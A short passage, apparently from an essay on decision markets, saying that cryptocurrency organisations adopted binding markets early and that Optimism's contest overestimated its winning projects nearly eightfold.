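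Cryptocurrency organisations could adopt binding decision markets without seeking permission, because their software can carry out whatever the market decides and their members had already agreed to be governed by it. Binding markets therefore came early in organisations that resemble the company with a share price in Hanson's sequence, but there have been very few in the middle of that sequence. An agency choosing between suppliers would need forecasts of something other than a price. Optimism's contest is the closest example with published forecasts and results, and its forecasts for the winning projects were nearly eight times too high.
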